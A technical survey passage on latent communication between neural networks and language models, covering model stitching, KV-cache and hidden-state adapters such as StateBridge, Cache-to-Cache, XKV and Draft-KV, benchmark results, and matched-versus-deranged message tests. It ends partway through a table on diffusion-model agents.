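Stitching can work without a trained sender. Smith and colleagues generated random vectors in clusters, one for each class, and stitching them into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier gave 100% accuracy. In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 was classified as an 8. They think these stitches worked largely because the sender's states formed well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

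This weakens the case for the Anna Karenina view, though it doesn't disprove it. Networks that learn the same things may well be easy to stitch, but some networks that learn completely different things are easy to stitch too.

Direct matching did not fully solve the problem either. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a network on images with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class, then stitched it into a network trained on the same images without the pixel. At late layers, every fitting method they tried, including direct matching, gave high agreement with the receiver.

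To solve this, Athanasiadis and colleagues fit the map on artificial images. They adjust random noise until it produces almost the same state in the sender as a real image does. If the sender relies only on the coloured pixel, the artificial image need not contain anything else that the receiver would recognise. The receiver's own response to that image is then a poor target for the fit, which exposes the mismatch. With these images, agreement between the two networks fell to chance within a few layers, while networks that differed only in their seed remained much more compatible. They found no single best version of the method and tested it only on image classifiers.

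A failed stitch can be misleading too because, as Smith and colleagues point out, training may have missed a good map. The join itself can also reduce performance. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) shows this with networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Its stitches pass a single vector to layers that normally receive a whole sequence. A network stitched to itself this way kept between 29% and 99% of its performance, depending on the layer.

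A builder can still use a task-trained map as an adapter, but success on the training task is weak evidence that the map conveyed the sender's message. In the colour experiment, the link between red and a particular digit came entirely from the labels used to train the stitch. A new message, such as an eleventh colour, would expose this, because nothing about the colour determines which digit it stands for.

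## Building a channel between language models

The work needed to build a channel between two language models depends mainly on what they already share. Copies of one model can exchange KV caches without an adapter. Models fine-tuned from the same base can reuse most of each other's caches. Unrelated models need a trained translation, either for each pair or for each model. All of these require access to internal states, so a model available only through an API has to communicate in text.

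### Identical weights

LatentMAS, the cache-passing system that Zou and colleagues compared with text, connects copies of one model. Each agent processes its prompt, then runs further steps without writing tokens, feeding its last-layer state back in as the next input embedding. The next agent prepends the resulting cache to its own at every layer, and only the last agent writes text.

The cache needs no translation, but the states fed back to the input do. Zou and colleagues multiply these states by a matrix that they compute once from the model's output and input embedding tables.

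StateBridge, a method by Peng and colleagues, sends last-layer states as the message. Every vector therefore has to fit the input layer, where vectors in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times shorter than last-layer states. StateBridge converts the last 64 states in three steps.

1. Look up the input embeddings of the 64 tokens that go with the states. Centre and whiten both sets, fit the Procrustes rotation from the states to the embeddings, then undo the whitening of the embeddings and add back their average.
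2. Rescale each vector to the average length of the embeddings in the vocabulary.
3. Move each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest vocabulary embedding.

The receiver gets the 64 vectors as a prefix to its prompt. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks of science, medicine, arithmetic and programming.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 71.6 |
| Four agents, text | 78.9 |
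| Four agents, LatentMAS | 80.0 |
| Four agents, StateBridge | 82.4 |
| StateBridge without step 3 | 80.2 |
| StateBridge without step 2 | 79.5 |
| StateBridge with ridge regression in place of the rotation | 74.9 |
| Random vectors as the prefix | 48.8 |

StateBridge also did better than text on OLMo3-7B-Think (76.7 against 73.9), where LatentMAS did badly. The cause of LatentMAS's poor result is unclear. Peng and colleagues suggest that passing caches fails when models have different layer structures, but all the agents in each run had the same weights, so their layers matched exactly.

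### Does StateBridge send more than its tokens?

Peng and colleagues say the rotation outperforms ridge regression because only the rotation preserves the distances and angles between the states. Most of the gap comes from the two programming benchmarks, where ridge regression lost 14 and 19 points. It lost at most 2.3 points on the other three.

The geometric explanation has a weakness, because the fit uses only 64 pairs in 2,560 dimensions, so a map can match every pair exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that ridge regression produces such a map as its penalty approaches zero. In that limit, the translated states equal the token embeddings, so the receiver gets no more information than the last 64 tokens of text would have given it.

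They don't take the same limit for their own method, but the result is the same, because whitening removes the geometry before the rotation can preserve it. After centring, 64 states in general position span 63 dimensions. Complete whitening gives them equal variance in all 63, which puts every state at the same distance from every other, whatever the distances were before. With one whitened state per row of $S_w$, and $\lambda$ as the small constant that regularises the whitening,

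$$S_wS_w^\top\;\to\;64\,I-\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\quad\text{as }\lambda\to 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of 64 ones. The right-hand side contains nothing about the original states. The whitened embeddings have the same distances, so a rotation can lay each state exactly on the embedding of its own token. Undoing the whitening of the embeddings then returns the embeddings. (If a token occurs twice, its two embeddings coincide, but the limit is still the same.)

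StateBridge uses $\lambda=0.001$, which is probably tiny compared with the variance of the final-layer states, because those vectors have large norms. If so, the first step's output depends almost entirely on the tokens.

The experiments don't settle whether the states add anything beyond the plain embeddings of the last 64 tokens, because no control sends those embeddings instead. A control that sent random vectors scored far below a single model working alone, so it mainly shows that a bad prefix does harm. In one example, the receiver restated a medical plan using the term "koilonychia", which did not appear in the last 16 tokens. But the receiver could have supplied the term from its own knowledge, since it is the medical name for a symptom of the disease those tokens mentioned.

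The 7.5-point difference between the two maps' scores counts against this explanation. If both maps returned nearly the token embeddings, their scores should be close, so at least one must have returned something else in the experiments. A builder can check what a map returns by measuring how far the translated vectors are from the token embeddings before sending them.

### Variants fine-tuned from one base

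Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so two variants of the same base model produce similar caches for the same text. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to save computation. The receiver reuses the sender's cache at most layers and recomputes it at the layers where reuse would harm its output. These layers vary between pairs of models, so the builder has to identify them beforehand by testing each pair on example texts.

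Recomputing a layer's keys and values requires the hidden states that enter that layer, so the sender has to supply those hidden states along with its cache at each layer where recomputation begins. The method needs no trained adapter, but it only works between models with the same architecture. It saves the receiver from processing a text again but doesn't give it a new kind of message.

### Different models that have the same input

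Models with different architectures need a trained adapter. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adapter for two models that have processed the same prompt. The adapter adds a correction to the receiving model's cache at each token. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes how this adapter works for the keys at one layer.

1. *Projection.* The adapter joins the two models' keys for a token into one long vector and projects it to the receiver's hidden width.
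2. *Fusion.* A small network mixes the two models' information. From the result, the adapter computes a proposed change $\Delta$ for each of the receiver's heads and a weight $\alpha$ for each change.
3. *Gating.* A learned switch $g$, which is either 0 or 1 once training is over, decides whether this layer receives any correction.

The receiver's new keys are

$$K_R'=K_R+g\,(\alpha\odot\Delta),$$

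where $\odot$ multiplies each head's change by its weight. A second copy of the adapter does the same for the values. Both language models stay frozen.

The first version of *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) reported average accuracy 8.5% to 10.5% higher than that of the individual models and 3% to 5% higher than with text messages, with about half the delay. *See What I See, Know What I Think* later found that receivers scored lower with the adapter than alone on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in all six pairs of Qwen3 models. The receivers also wrote much shorter answers with the adapter, which may explain part of the loss.

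Cache-to-Cache adapters are also large. For two models with 1.1 billion parameters in total, the adapter has 478 million parameters and takes up 956 MB. Rossi and colleagues reduced the size by sending keys and values together through a narrow layer. With 256 numbers per token in that layer, the adapter took up 107 MB and raised the receiver's weighted average score on four multiple-choice tests from 23.6% to 32.9%, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache. A version with 128 numbers per token, applied at only 9 of the receiver's 28 layers, took up 13 MB and scored 31.3%.

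A layer of 512 numbers predicted held-out text best but scored lower on the tests than a layer of 256, so builders should choose the width by testing each one on the task itself. The smaller adapters only cut training time from 66 to 52 seconds per step, because running the two frozen models takes most of that time. These results come from one pair of very small models.

### Sending a cache to a receiver that lacks the input

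Adapters that correct a cache token by token don't work when the receiver has processed a different text, because its tokens have no counterparts in the sender's cache. *See What I See, Know What I Think* shows how much a different text changes what a channel has to carry. In an experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B, the researchers kept only some of the cache's 288 groups, one for each key-value head at each layer, and set the rest to zero.

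When the receiver also had the question, ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. Ten groups chosen at random gave 88.4%. When the receiver didn't have the question, accuracy was still low with 150 groups, and reached 83.4% with 250 and 88.0% with all of them. When the receiver can see the question, high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the cache conveyed much.

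For pairs of different models, the same researchers translate the sender's entire cache, which they call *dense alignment*. First they decide which parts correspond. If the sender has $L_S$ layers and the receiver $L_R$, the receiver's layer $l$ gets its cache from the sender's layer

$$a(l)=\min\!\big(\mathrm{round}(l\,L_S/L_R),\;L_S-1\big),$$

counting layers from zero. With a 28-layer sender and a 36-layer receiver, layer 20 of the receiver is paired with layer 16 of the sender. Key-value heads are paired in order. If the sender has fewer than the receiver, some serve twice, and if it has more, the adapter ignores the extra ones.

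Next, the adapter undoes the rotation that encodes each key's position. It translates the keys and values with a separate small network for each group, then rotates the new keys to match their positions in the receiver's context. Each network expands its input 16-fold before reducing it again, so the adapter needs about 300 million parameters for a receiver like Qwen3-4B, whose heads each have 128 numbers.

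The adapter first trains for 30,000 steps to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text. It then trains for another 2,000 steps to make the receiver write correct solutions to mathematics and science questions. The receiver gets both the question and the cache in half of the second-phase examples, and only the cache in the rest.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

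| Message | GSM8K, question visible | GSM8K, hidden | MATH-500, question visible | MATH-500, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | – | 44.2% | – |
| Text | 89.4% | 28.0% | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 72.5% | 0.4% | 37.4% | 2.4% |
| Dense alignment | 91.8% | 91.4% | 83.4% | 81.6% |

Dense alignment can deliver a question that the receiver has never seen. Cache-to-Cache, which was not designed for this, scored between 0% and 3% on MATH-500 in all six model pairs.

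The comparison with text is less convincing. Qwen3-8B alone solves 81.1% of the GSM8K problems, so a text message containing just its answer should have let the receiver score far more than 28%. The text baseline also scored close to chance on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the gain over the receiver alone may come from training. Qwen3-4B wrote about 1,000 tokens per question without a message, while receivers given the translated cache and the question typically wrote 400 to 500, so the adapter probably also changed how they answer. On two medical and general-knowledge tests outside the training tasks, text did better than the translated cache in 11 of 12 comparisons when the receiver had the question.

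Another test split the documents among three agents. Two senders encoded their documents before any question was asked, and a third agent answered using their translated caches and its own documents. With the same two model sizes, 56.0% of answers exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 35.9% when the third agent received the question and all the documents as text. Both setups used the same evidence, but the adapter had been trained for 5,000 steps on this task, so it is hard to say how much the caches themselves helped.

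The main drawback is bandwidth. A message takes 27 to 30 MB, compared with 3 to 4 kB for the text the agents would otherwise send.

### Sending a summary of the cache

A channel can avoid both matching tokens and sending a large message by compressing the cache into a few vectors. Rossi and colleagues do this in LCF-X, an extension of their method. At each layer, the adapter takes a weighted average of the sender's keys and values for each head, first within each passage and then across passages. It then uses this single summary when correcting every position of the receiver's cache.

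Rossi and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-0.6B half each of the paragraphs needed to answer questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires combining two documents. LCF-X scored 35.1 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while text messages scored at most 32.7. With LCF-X, the first word of the answer came after 48 milliseconds instead of 410. But the untrained receiver scored only 30.0 with every paragraph in its prompt, so part of the gain must come from training on HotpotQA. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this training from that of the communication method.

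Using one summary for the whole receiver tightly limits how much information can get through, and the sender's side produces that summary without using what the receiver already has. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a four-stage method called XKV.

1. It summarises both models' caches, with one to three summaries per head and layer.
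2. A learned matrix converts the sender's layers into the receiver's. For 28 and 36 layers it has 36 rows and 28 columns, so every receiver layer can draw on every sender layer.
3. A small network combines the summaries into one vector for each receiver layer, and an attention step lets these vectors exchange information.
4. Each entry in the receiver's cache then queries these vectors and gets its own correction.

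The last stage starts with weights of zero, so an untrained adapter doesn't change the receiver's behaviour. The models can have different tokenisers, depths and head sizes, because the summaries don't depend on token positions and trained matrices handle the other differences. With Qwen3-0.6B as the sender, three summaries per head and layer take up about a third of a megabyte at two bytes per number, regardless of the text's length.

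Liu and colleagues tested every ordered pairing of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, including each model with itself, on five sets of questions with the evidence split between the two models. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 49.8 for a version of LCF-X that they adapted to mismatched models and 48.9 for text. XKV took about a sixth of a second per question, nearly seven times faster than text, and its adapters averaged 4.55 million parameters. Text still did better in some cases. When Llama sent to Gemma, text scored 21.9 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and XKV scored 12.2.

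Some of these gains may also come from tuning to the task. The adapter reads the receiver's own cache and trains on correct answers, so it could improve the receiver's answers even without a useful message. Liu and colleagues tested XKV with several parts removed, but never without the sender. Each adapter is also specific to one sender, one receiver and one set of questions, so kvloom, a public implementation, provides 30 of them for six ordered model pairs.

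### Training the receiver to use hidden states

Another option is to train the receiver along with the adapter. Du and colleagues do this in Interlat, where the sender passes on its last-layer states for a written plan. The adapter consists of one attention step and a projection. Early training replaces some of the states with embeddings of the plan's words, so that the receiver can learn to use states gradually. Training also rewards the receiver for responding differently when the message comes from another task.

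In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Qwen2.5-7B completed 70.5% of tasks in familiar settings with Interlat's latent messages, 64.3% with text plans and 62.1% with no message. Latent messages from the wrong task gave 61.4%, about the same as no message. Without the adapter, success fell to 4.1%, although the receiver still wrote fluent text. Without the gradual introduction of states, success was 33.1%.

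Interlat also works between model families. Llama-3.1-8B completed 71.0% of tasks when trained on states from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.7% when trained on states from its own family.

Du and colleagues then trained the sender to produce shorter messages. An eight-state message took 0.20 seconds to generate, compared with 9.19 seconds for a full message, and gave a 66.4% success rate in familiar settings. In unfamiliar settings the success rate was 60.5%, slightly below the 62.2% without any message, so eight states seem to be too few there. The larger drawback is that the builder has to train and store a modified receiver, so the method can't be used when a deployed model's weights must stay fixed.

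### One common space for many models

Translating directly between $n$ models takes $n(n-1)$ adapters, one for each direction between each pair. If the models share a common space, each needs only one encoder and one decoder. Dery and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to key-value caches in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, and also use the shared space to move *soft prompts* (trained vectors that stand in for written instructions) between models.

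Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common space for hidden states called the Universal Activation Bus, mainly so that tools for interpreting one model would work on others. For model $m$ and a hidden state $h$ from its middle layer, the encoder and decoder are

$$E_m(h)=\Phi^{\text{in}}\big(A_m^{\text{enc}}N_m(h)\big),\qquad D_m(z)=N_m^{-1}\big(A_m^{\text{dec}}\,\Phi^{\text{out}}(z)\big).$$

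$N_m$ standardises and whitens the model's states. The model's adapter pair, $A_m^{\text{enc}}$ and $A_m^{\text{dec}}$, are linear maps into and out of a 3,072-dimensional space. $\Phi^{\text{in}}$ and $\Phi^{\text{out}}$ are small networks that all the models share. Computing $D_n(E_m(h))$ translates a state $h$ from model $m$ to model $n$.

Kim and colleagues built the shared space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They used only positions where a token ended at the same character in all four models, because the tokenisers differ. Training aimed to make each encoded state decodable into both the original state and the other models' states for the same text, and to keep the four models' encodings of that text close together.

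They then froze everything and added a new model, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its own two linear maps. If $S$ is the set of the four original models and $z_m(x)$ is model $m$'s encoded state for text $x$, the target for the new model $u$ is the average

$$c(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}z_m(x),$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}+\mathbb{E}_x\lVert z_u(x)-c(x)\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the error after a trip into the space and back. The existing adapters don't change, so a newcomer can't break a connection that already works.

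The connection was tested by encoding a state from one model and searching for the matching text among 3,600 encoded states from another. With 3,000 matched positions for training, the search found the right text 88% to 90% of the time for OLMo. Accuracy rose to 99.6% with 10,000 positions and was about the same with 100,000. The normalisation used about 200,000 more states per model, but these don't need to be matched.

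The search is much harder when many of the texts are similar, and for OLMo it found the exact match in such sets only 61% to 69% of the time. OLMo's states also lost about a quarter of their variance when mapped into the space and back, probably because they have 4,096 dimensions and the space has 3,072.

The bus covers only some of the models considered for it. Before building it, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from each of nine candidate models to Llama-3.2-3B and ran a similar search among 4,096 states. They accepted the four candidates that scored 98.6% or more. The other five, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, scored below 5%. A low score on this test doesn't rule out other kinds of channel. Dense alignment connected a version of Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, and with the question visible the receiver solved 90.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with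 82.4% alone. That adapter used nonlinear maps on the cache, which may explain why it worked despite Mistral-7B's low score in the regression test.

### Continuing from another model's state

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a receiver can use a translated state. They gave two models the same text, translated the first model's middle-layer state at the last token, and put it in place of the second model's own. The second model's upper layers then predicted the next token.

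Across 20 directed pairs of models, with 1,000 texts per pair, the prediction made from the translated state matched the receiving model's own prediction 72% to 88% of the time. Without any exchange, the two models agreed on 59% to 67% of predictions. The translated state therefore gave the upper layers much of the information required for the prediction, and the result resembled the receiving model's output more than the sending model's. When the prompt was a question about which AI model was responding, Qwen's upper layers produced "Qwen" from a state computed by Llama.

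The receiving model had already processed the same text, and the test replaced only its state at the last position, so its upper layers could still use its own states for all the earlier tokens. Those states may explain some of the agreement, although setting the middle-layer state to zero in a separate test badly damaged the predictions. If the receiver had not seen the text, the sender would need to translate a state for every token, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

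### Counting adapters and choosing a method

Translating directly between every two of five models requires 20 adapters, one for each direction. If the models use a common space instead, each needs one pair of adapters to translate into and out of it, for a total of five pairs. Adding a sixth model requires ten more direct adapters, or one more pair with a common space.

The bus saves training runs more than parameters. Its five adapter pairs have about 91 million parameters, not counting the shared networks, which is about the same as twenty XKV adapters of average size. But each of those twenty would need its own training run for every set of questions, while OLMo joined the bus with a single run on unlabelled text. The common space must be trained first, though, and that training compares every pair of the original models. With only two or three models, directed adapters are usually simpler.

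| Situation | Option | What the builder has to fit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, fast link | Pass the KV cache, as in LatentMAS | Nothing for the cache | Large messages, and poor results with OLMo3 |
| Copies of one model, small messages | StateBridge | A rotation, computed directly | May send little more than the last 64 tokens |
| Variants of one base, same text | DroidSpeak | A choice of layers to recompute | Requires the same architecture |
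| Different models, same input | Cache-to-Cache or the smaller Latent Cache Flow | One adapter per direction | Fails if the receiver lacks the input |
| Different models, receiver lacks the input | Dense alignment | About 300 million parameters per direction | Messages of around 30 MB |
| Different models, each with part of the evidence | XKV | About 5 million parameters per direction and task | Tested only on models of up to 3 billion parameters |
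| A receiver that can be retrained | Interlat | The adapter and the receiver | Produces a modified receiver |
| Many models, with new ones joining | Universal Activation Bus | One adapter pair per model | Excludes many models, and untested for sending new text |
| No access to internal states | Text | Nothing | Slower, because the sender has to write every token |

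## Checking that the receiver uses the message

A receiver that answers more questions correctly with a latent channel may not be using the messages. Most channels between different models include a trained adapter, and training it can improve the receiver's answers regardless of what the messages contain. The Cache-to-Cache adapter, for example, could learn corrections from the receiver's own cache alone, such as how to put an answer in the expected form. A receiver working alone has had no such training, so comparing the two measures the combined effect of training and communication.

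### System gain and pairing gain

To separate the two effects, one can change the message and keep everything else the same. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, compare three conditions on the same questions. The receiver gets the sender's message for the current question (*matched*), its message for a different question (*deranged*), or no message. If the accuracies are $A_M$, $A_D$ and $A_R$, then

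$$G=A_M-A_R,\qquad P=A_M-A_D.$$

The *system gain* $G$ is the value of the whole installation, including the adapter's training. The *pairing gain* $P$ is the value of getting the right message. A derangement is a reshuffle that leaves nothing in its original place, so the deranged condition uses the same messages as the matched one but assigns each one to a different question.

The first three rows below are for Cache-to-Cache, with Qwen2.5-0.5B sending to Qwen3-0.6B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The last row uses Du and colleagues' figures for Interlat with Qwen2.5-7B on familiar household tasks.

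| Channel and test | Matched | Deranged | Receiver alone | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 42.92 | 43.39 | 30.63 | +12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 54.52 | 54.10 | 39.08 | +15.44 | +0.42 |
| Cache-to-Cache, OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 52.60 | 52.60 | 39.20 | +13.40 | 0.00 |
| Interlat, ALFWorld | 70.48 | 61.43 | 62.14 | +8.34 | +9.05 |

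Cache-to-Cache improved the receiver's score on MMLU-Redux by more than 12 points, but messages about unrelated questions worked slightly better than messages about the question being asked. Interlat's improvement disappeared when the message came from another task.

A positive pairing gain doesn't prove that a channel is useful, because

$$P=G+(A_R-A_D),$$

and the term in brackets is the harm done by a wrong message. In one test of the channel that Wu and colleagues propose, the receiver scored 21.91% with matched messages, 14.47% with deranged ones and 32.28% alone. The pairing gain was 7.44 points, so the receiver was using the messages, but it would have done 10.37 points better without them.

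### Gains that survive the wrong message

In their September 2026 audit, Wu and colleagues also tested LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model, on two datasets. The largest pairing gain across these two tests and the three Cache-to-Cache tests was 0.60 points, for LatentMAS on ARC-Challenge, where the system gain was 4.86 points.

The Cache-to-Cache figures come from one published adapter, so the researchers also trained their own. On the model pairs in the original paper, their adapters came within 0.44 points of the published accuracies. They then computed 20 confidence intervals for the pairing gain, using three checkpoints of one adapter and a second adapter with Llama-3.2-3B as the sender. Thirteen of the intervals included zero, but the largest estimate was 2.80 points, for the Llama adapter on OpenBookQA, so some of the message's content may reach the receiver in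 some model pairs.

An *adapter-only* control estimates how much the adapter contributes without the right message. It runs the adapter on messages from five other questions and gives the receiver the average of the outputs. On MMLU-Redux this produced 41.23% accuracy, which is 96% of the matched score. That percentage overstates the adapter's contribution, because the receiver alone reaches 71% of the matched score. As a share of the system's gain over the receiver alone, the control kept 86% on MMLU-Redux and 73% on OpenBookQA.

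If a channel carries useful information from the sender, a stronger sender should improve the receiver's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues replaced a Qwen3-0.6B sender with Qwen3-8B, the sender's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, but the accuracy of the Cache-to-Cache system rose by only 3.54 points. However, the receiver, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored between about 33% and 37% with these retrained adapters and 37.45% alone. Because the adapters never helped this receiver, the comparison doesn't show how much a stronger sender would add where Cache-to-Cache does help.

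### When the receiver needs the message

A pairing gain near zero can mean that the channel fails to convey content or that the receiver does not need it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) separates these explanations with a task the receiver cannot solve alone. The sender reads four made-up facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question about which of four names goes with a given word.

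With LatentMAS connecting copies of Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender read a similar list that didn't contain the answer, accuracy fell to about 24%, close to chance. With deranged messages, accuracy was 11%, because the receiver usually chose the answer that the wrong list pointed to.

LatentMAS can therefore convey content almost perfectly. But on ordinary benchmarks, the receivers already had the question and could do without the message. The pairing gain was zero for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and at most 1.52 points in the seven tests with Qwen3 models.

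Cache-to-Cache failed even when the receiver needed the facts. It scored 23.0% with matched messages and 22.7% with mismatched ones, while a receiver given the facts as text scored almost 100%. It failed partly because the adapter is designed for two models that have read the same input. KVComm, which passes on the cache from selected layers (11 of 36 here), scored 31.6% with matched messages and 22.6% with mismatched ones.

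Cheng and colleagues also show why replacing a message with zeros is a worse test than replacing it with a message from another question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, replacing the LatentMAS cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Anyone who tested only with zeros would have credited the message's content with a gain that any normal cache could provide.

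A small overall effect can also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that LatentMAS lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 1.00 point. A message from a different question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and using the right message recovered 5.17 of them. On MATH-500, LatentMAS raised accuracy by 15.00 points, 8.33 of which remained when the message came from a different question. These estimates rest on 100 questions for GSM8K and 60 for MATH-500. With 500 GSM8K questions and five runs, Cheng and colleagues found that the right message improved the same model's accuracy by only 1.52 points over a mismatched one, so the effect sizes in the smaller study are uncertain.

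### Draft-KV

Wu and colleagues designed Draft-KV to make the receiver depend on the message. The sender first attempts the question, then sends states from that attempt to the receiver.

1. The sender writes a draft answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. It processes the question and draft together, and the channel collects the keys and values at four layers, exposing only those for the draft's tokens.
3. At each of these layers, one matrix translates the keys to the receiver's width and another translates the values.
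4. The receiver attends to the translated entries with its own queries, in a branch separate from its normal attention. A trained gate for each key-value head sets how much the branch adds to the receiver's states.

Both language models stay frozen. For one token at one layer, Qwen3-8B's keys contain 1,024 numbers and Qwen2.5-0.5B's contain 128, split between two heads. The values have the same widths, so the interface has 4 × (2 × 1,024 × 128 + 2) = 1,048,584 trainable parameters.

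Using draft states matters because question states contain nothing that the sender works out while writing its answer. Wu and colleagues trained a version of the interface on question states, with Qwen3-1.7B as the sender. On MMLU-Redux, it had a system gain of 6.14 points but a pairing gain of only 0.09. With draft states, the system gain was 27.62 points and the pairing gain was 28.23.

Training has three stages. The receiver first learns to reproduce a hidden text, including a code unique to each example, from the translated states alone. It then learns to answer ordinary requests with the help of drafts, which may be wrong. The last stage uses school science questions and minimises, for each question,

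$$N_M+0.1\,\max(0,\;N_D-N_R-0.1),$$

where $N_M$, $N_D$ and $N_R$ are the average losses per token of the correct answer with a matched message, a deranged message and no message. The second term penalises the interface only when a wrong message does clearly more harm than silence. Removing it raised the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge from 45.90 to 47.02 points although matched accuracy fell by 0.59, because wrong messages became more harmful.

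When Qwen3-8B sent messages to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the receiver scored 78.04% on MMLU-Redux with matched messages, 36.40% with deranged ones and 37.45% alone. The system gain (matched minus alone) is 40.59 points and the pairing gain (matched minus deranged) is 41.64, so only 1.05 points of the pairing gain come from deranged messages harming the receiver. The stronger sender also helped a great deal, since matched accuracy was only 46.11% when Qwen3-0.6B was the sender and the interface was the same size.

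This is strong evidence that the receiver uses the draft, but weaker evidence that the states convey more than the draft's text. For multiple-choice questions, the sender is told to end the draft with its chosen answer in full, so the receiver only has to pick the matching option. The receiver scored 72.05% when given the same draft as text. However, it had no training in reading text drafts, while the Draft-KV interface had 25,000 training updates. A fairer test would also train a small adapter on the text drafts.

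The receiver doesn't simply copy the sender's answers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the sender on ARC-Challenge, the receiver correctly answered 58 of the 241 questions that the sender got wrong and missed only 10 of the 931 that the sender got right. Wu and colleagues did not test deliberately misleading drafts for the current question, which are a more realistic danger than drafts about something else.

Draft-KV also saves no time over text, because the sender still has to write the draft. With the 8B sender, a question took 12.02 seconds with Draft-KV and 11.93 with text. When the two models held different parts of the evidence, the system gain was much smaller, averaging 2.51 points over 14 tests, but in half of those tests the system did better than either model alone. On HotpotQA with the 8B sender, for example, the system scored 42.48%, compared with 35.21% for the sender alone and 32.28% for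 the receiver alone.

### Well-aligned states that do not transfer

Measuring how similar the translated states are to the receiver's own cannot replace these tests. Zhang and Xin fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M, about two-thirds of the way up each model. In June 2026 they reported that the map explained 88% of the variance in the receiver's normalised states. But inserting the translated states cut the receiver's accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, from 8.8% to below 1%.

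The length of the translated states explains little of this failure. The map had learned to predict states scaled to length one, so its outputs averaged 0.85 in length, while the receiver's own states averaged 68.70. Correcting the length raised accuracy only from 0.25% to 0.76%. Accuracy was higher when the translated state had less influence on the receiver. It was 4.9% for a blend with a weight of 0.30 on the translated state, and 9.3% when the translated state was added at a strength of 0.01, which was not distinguishable from sending nothing.

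Zhang and Xin attribute most of the remaining failure to errors in the direction or distribution of the translated states. They suggest training the map to improve the receiver's answers rather than to match the receiver's own states. Their explanation is plausible. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 differ by about 23% of that length, or 16 units for states of this size. If most of a state is common to all inputs, the part that distinguishes one question from another could be smaller than this error. Replacing the unusually large state at the first token may also have caused some of the damage, since the researchers replaced states along the whole prompt.

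Cárdenas Piepereit's August 2026 study also found that alignment well above chance did not ensure transfer. The translated states affected generation in only one of three pairs of decoder-only models. The test inserted the translated state at the last token of the prompt "Answer:", halfway through the receiver's layers, and the receiver then generated 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the receiver's representation of that text was closer to the correct question than to the other 19.

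The successful pair, Qwen2-0.5B sending to Phi-3-mini, had seven successes in 30 trials and none with states from a wrong question. After correction for testing three pairs, the p-value was 0.047. Even this is weak evidence, because the 30 trials were ten questions run three times each, and the statistical test treats every trial as independent. The seven successes could have come from as few as three questions.

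In the successful trials, the states seem to have conveyed a topic more than a question. A state for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and one for a question about bicycle wheels led to text about animals' legs.

Both failed pairs had Mistral-7B as the receiver. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests the model's size, its lack of instruction tuning, its four-bit weights and the choice of layer as possible causes, but does not choose between them. Four-bit weights alone are an unlikely cause, since Phi-3-mini had them too. Each translated vector summarised a whole question but replaced the state of a single token, and this mismatch could also have weakened the results for all three pairs.

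### Diffusion models trained to use their messages

Most language models write from left to right. A *diffusion language model* starts with masked tokens and revises the whole text over several passes, so another model's message can arrive while the answer is still changing. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) reported large pairing gains for channels between such models. Each message is four vectors of 128 numbers. A small adapter, trained separately for each task, writes and reads the messages while the language models stay frozen.

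The first task splits a chain of lookup facts between two copies of a small model, Tiny-A2D. In the second, one copy of Dream-7B is told which of ten codes to find, and the other is given the list. The third uses QASC, a set of science questions that each require two facts, and gives one fact to each copy of Dream-7B.

| Task | No message | Matched | Deranged | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
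| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | +63.6 |
| Finding a code | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | +100.0 |
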